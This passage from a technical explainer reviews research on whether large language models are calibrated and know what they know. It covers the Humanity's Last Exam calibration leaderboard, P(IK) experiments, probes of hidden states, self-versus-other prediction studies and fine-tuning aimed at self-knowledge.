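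Across the models in Cacioli's study, the correlation between accuracy and delta was 0.16, which suggests no clear relationship in either direction. Cacioli nevertheless describes accuracy and self-monitoring as "largely inverted", meaning that the more accurate models were worse at withdrawing errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ranked 13th for accuracy and second for average delta.

Asking models about a task before they try it gives similarly mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, though most had an AUROC above chance. The researchers ordered the models in each family by general ability rather than size. They measured ability as the average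 score on four benchmarks, one of which was the source of the programming tasks. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their success. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows that a model can make better decisions without learning to rank tasks better. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to turn down about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though its AUROC didn't improve. Rejecting half at random would have earned nothing on average, so the model must have used an existing ability to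 distinguish tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The best regular source is Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard questions written by academic specialists, in which models state their confidence in each answer. The Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale, also uses miscalibration on it as one of six measures in a risk index for frontier models, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

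The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error. Like ECE it sorts answers into bins by confidence, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

Large gaps therefore count for more than in ECE. A model that is certain of every answer has an RMS error equal to its share of wrong answers, which the last column below gives for comparison. The first two rows are the leaders in late November 2026. The other models' names and scores come from the February and May 2026 versions of Wikipedia's article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

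| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if certain of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |
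| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94.3 |

Calibration error on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* has clearly fallen. When the test first appeared, models had errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. In August 2025, the top model scored 25.3% with an error of 50. Most of the fall since then could come from higher accuracy alone. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its RMS calibration error, so average confidence was at most about 81% for GPT-5 Pro and 82% for its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro. The newer model's accuracy was 13 points higher and its error 11 points lower, which is about what would have happened if its confidence had not changed.

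The second-placed model is an exception. Its error is only 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with almost the same accuracy, has an error of 51, close to that of a model that always states 100% confidence. The second-placed model's average confidence can be no higher than 66.5%, so models with similar accuracy can state very different levels of confidence. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so the lower error might come from good judgement about individual answers or just from lower confidence overall.

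Two features of the test make models look more overconfident than they are. First, the organisers accepted a question only if several frontier models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions picked because models get them wrong. This effect is strongest for the older models used in the selection, so part of the improvement since then may come from how the questions were chosen rather than from better calibration. Second, the answer key has mistakes. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is counted as confidently wrong. The Center for AI Safety has since released HLE-Rolling,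 a separate version of the test that it keeps updating and cleaning up.

The result can reverse on easy questions. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on GSM8K, and more so than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning models stated lower confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* than on GSM8K, but the drop was too small for the increase in difficulty. Changing the prompt also changed o3's calibration on GSM8K.

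### What changes along with size

A new product generation usually differs from the last in size, pretraining data and post-training, so comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, or GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.4 Pro, measures the combined effect of these changes. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so people outside the company can't tell how much size changed.

Factors other than size can also have large effects. Llama 3.1 8B has as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but newer training. In Chhikara's tests on TriviaQA without answer options, Llama 3 8B had 67% accuracy and an ECE of 0.221, while Llama 3.1 8B had 75% and 0.153. These improvements are about half as large as those from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B, which had 83% accuracy and an ECE of 0.070.

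Differences in post-training can matter even more for discrimination. Cacioli tested two versions of Qwen's 80B model. The Instruct version had an average withdraw delta of 29.5 points, while the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, kept nearly all its answers and had a delta of 1.5. That 28-point gap is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models. Reasoning doesn't always make models keep more answers. DeepSeek's R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, including many correct ones, whereas DeepSeek's V3.2 without extended reasoning kept almost all of its answers on the self-monitoring task.

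Comparing models within a family released in several sizes at once, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, comes closer to isolating the effect of size, though developers may adjust the data or the post-training for each size. A clean test would take base models that differ only in size, such as Pythia, give them identical post-training, and report AUROC as well as ECE. Without such a test, the most direct sign that size still helps after post-training is the rise in AUROC across the five Qwen2.5 models. The results for the three Llama models in the same study are nearly flat, which is a reason not to generalise from the Qwen2.5 result.

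## Tests of whether a model knows itself or only the question

A model can predict its own successes from the difficulty of the questions, without using any information about itself. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A predictor that gives 0.9 to each easy question and 0.1 to each hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, whichever model it is predicting. If larger models are better at telling easy questions from hard ones, their self-assessment will improve with size even without any gain in self-knowledge.

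On real question sets, whether a model will answer correctly can be predicted fairly well from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly using only a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which had no access to Llama. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of factual questions. Topic and question type help such a predictor, since Llama is better at some subjects than others and can guess the answer to a question with two options.

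Larger models are also better at judging other models' answers, as described earlier, which suggests a general skill. To isolate self-knowledge, researchers give a model and a second model the same record of the first model's results. If the first model has private information about what it knows, it should predict its own successes better than the second model can.

### Two models with different knowledge

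Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter base models with the same architecture. They trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to give P(IK) for TriviaQA questions, using its own results.

The two models got many of the same questions right, so the informative questions are those that only one of them could answer. The table gives average P(IK) on these questions.

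| | 650 questions only the high-quality model got right | 826 questions only the web model got right |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality model's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Web model's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was about 6 points more confident on questions it answered correctly than on questions the other model answered correctly. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would make both models more confident on the same questions. But each model had trained on its own results, so it could have learned which topics it was good at, as an outsider would.

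Kadavath and colleagues therefore swapped the starting models. They trained both models on each set of results, which gave these AUROCs:

| Starting model | Predicting the high-quality model | Predicting the web model |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality model | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Web model | 0.863 | 0.872 |

The web model predicted its own correctness better than the high-quality model could, but the high-quality model had no such advantage in predicting its own. Only the web model may have had private information about itself. Alternatively, both models may have had an advantage of about 0.013 when predicting themselves, while the web model was also about 0.013 better at predicting in general. These two effects would cancel for predictions about the high-quality model (first column) and add up for predictions about the web model (second column). Two models are too few to tell which explanation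 is right, and because both were the same size, the comparison doesn't test whether self-knowledge grows with scale.

### One predictor for many models

Later researchers repeated the swap with larger, instruction-tuned models and found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Qwen scored higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it probably knew more of the right answers.

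To remove that benefit, they hid the answers and had the models predict from the question alone, as in P(IK). The two models then predicted about equally well. When predicting whether Llama had answered correctly, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would have done as well. Accuracy therefore leaves little room for private information to show.

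The second part of the study gives stronger evidence that much of the skill is shared across models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the answers of eight models and compared it with eight predictors each trained on one model. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. At predicting Qwen3-8B's correctness, it scored 0.867, while a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only for that task scored 0.835. On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

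The shared predictor was trained on eight times as many examples as each separate one, so it had more chances to learn which questions are hard and which answers are wrong. Its success shows that this general knowledge improves predictions more than a record of one model's results does, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of private information. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.849, against only 0.584 for Llama 3 70B's own P(True), but this comparison is even weaker evidence about private information because Llama had no training in judging answers. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) had already found that another model's token probabilities often ranked a model's answers better than the model's own stated confidence did.

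### Questions on which models disagree

Private information is hard to detect when models succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that reads one model's hidden state can estimate that model's chance of success, which usually predicts the other model's chance too.

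One study trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B after each model had read a question but before it answered. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states were generally no better than another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. On the questions where the two models' results differed, its own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. This advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe's AUROC and a perfect score, and it did not appear on maths questions.

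This is the best evidence that models contain private information about which facts they know, but the choice of questions exaggerates the advantage. If the rival probe has learned to rely on its own model's chance of success, that signal is misleading on every question where the models' results differ. The rival can then do worse even if the first model's hidden state reveals only general difficulty. This can happen only if some model has private information, so the objection casts doubt on the size of the effect but not on its existence.

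Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for the same kind of information in models' stated predictions. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and accepted only "yes" or "no". For every pair of models, they checked whether the more confident one was more likely to be right. If models have private self-knowledge, then when one answers "yes" and the other "no", cases where only the "yes" model is right should be more common than cases where only the "no" model is right.

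Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when the differences in confidence and in success are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The average was only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on the MATH dataset. Part of even this small effect comes from differences in overall ability. A weak model that always predicts failure and a strong one that always predicts success will have a positive τ, even though neither model's prediction depends on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every dataset except MATH.

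The MATH result came mainly from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other had not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and reported the outcome. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using its ability rather than assessing it. The resulting confidence estimate is still useful to a user, but the model makes it after thinking.

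They also compared one model's confidence with the consensus of all the models. The model's confidence is the share of its 20 replies that were "yes", and the consensus is the share of models that answered "yes". The figures below are AUROCs for using each measure to predict the named model's success.

| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
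| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The consensus did better in six of the seven cases. But averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the consensus can beat a model that has some private information. Yes-or-no replies also hide small differences, since a 6-point gap like the one in P(IK) would rarely turn a "no" into a "yes". The results therefore show that stated confidence contains little private information, while the probes suggest that the hidden states contain slightly more. Miao and Ungar found that models make little use of their internal accuracy signal when stating confidence, which would explain the difference.

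### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

The strongest evidence for privileged self-knowledge comes from a different task, in which models answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be or whether a chosen number would be even. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

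Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model computes its likely reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This fits the finding that models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. It also fits a calibration result. After training only on its most likely replies, Llama could estimate how often it would give various replies with an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's estimates of Llama.

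If a model can predict how often it will give each answer, it has an estimate of its own semantic confidence before it answers, which Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires for calibration. But a model can correctly predict that it will say "Jefferson" nine times in ten even when Jefferson is wrong.

Models don't always have an advantage in predicting even their own behaviour. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user questioned it (76.5% against 74.5%). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for either. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found an advantage for one pair of models on one task, but in other cases a stronger Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama did.

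Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, compared with 13 to 17 points for the newer models, and attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's weaker general abilities. The failures with 8-billion-parameter models would fit that explanation, but those tests also used harder questions about behaviour.

### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve self-knowledge directly. They asked a model a trivia question in one chat and, in a separate chat, asked whether it knew the answer. Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a "yes" or "no" that matches whether its answer was right.

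Their main measure is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that always says "yes" gains nothing by it. One that says "yes" for 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. On TriviaQA, the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

| Model | d′ before training | d′ after training |
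|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Before training, d′ rose with size. Afterwards, all three models had about the same d′, close to that of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). The larger model's original lead may therefore have come from being better at expressing what it knew, not from having more self-knowledge. Training may also have taught all three models which trivia questions are generally hard.

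Park and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. The gains carried over to a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know", so the model hadn't just learned one question format. In the most relevant test, they taught the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, and it then answered about half of the questions correctly. Training on ordinary trivia then raised its d′ on the invented events from 0.20 to 0.65.

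General difficulty is a poor explanation for that result, because only this model's training determined which of the invented facts it had learned. But that training also included the questions, so the model may have answered "yes" to those that were familiar. Familiarity is information about the model itself, but it doesn't establish whether the model could recall the answer. None of these controls has another model make the same predictions, so they don't show how much of the gain on real trivia depends on information that only the model itself has.

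### Varying size and post-training

The most direct comparison of model sizes found no growth in self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared six small and mid-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four tests, one of which measured accuracy by subject. After the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions of their own results had an average correlation with the actual results of 0.32 for the smaller models and 0.36 for the three frontier models. The frontier models' predictions about themselves fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

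Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a model, so a model's knowledge of itself could add little to a prediction of its accuracy. Other models' measured results predicted a model's accuracy with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.43 for the model's own predictions. Models can differ more on individual questions, since a model can be average at history and still not know a particular date.

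Two of the studies above also include a larger model. Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B and measured how much better each model's own hidden states were on questions where models disagreed. The advantage in AUROC for the 32B model was 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and zero on a third factual set, compared with 0.015, 0.015 and 0.016 for Qwen2.5 7B. Seo and colleagues compared Llama's hidden states with their small text encoder, after removing two-option questions or testing on new topics where the datasets allowed it:

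| Dataset | Advantage in AUROC, 8B | Advantage in AUROC, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| HotpotQA | 0.178 | 0.149 |
| ParaRel | 0.128 | 0.154 |
| Explain | 0.067 | 0.089 |

The average rises only from 0.121 to 0.128. These advantages are much larger than those Ashuach and colleagues found, probably because a tiny encoder is a weak baseline. A large language model extracts more information from a question than the encoder does, so part of its advantage may still come from judging difficulty.

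None of these studies runs the self-against-other test on several sizes of one model family, using equally capable other models for comparison, and none compares a base model with the assistant made from it. The closest evidence on post-training comes from turning reasoning on and off in the three frontier models. In two of them, reasoning improved predictions made from the test questions, but predictions about AI systems in general improved similarly.

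The effect of post-training is harder to test because post-training changes what a model can do as well as what it predicts. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour shifted, so the models had partly learned to describe how they behaved before the fine-tuning. A fair comparison would have to measure each model's successes again after every stage of training and give both predictors the new results.
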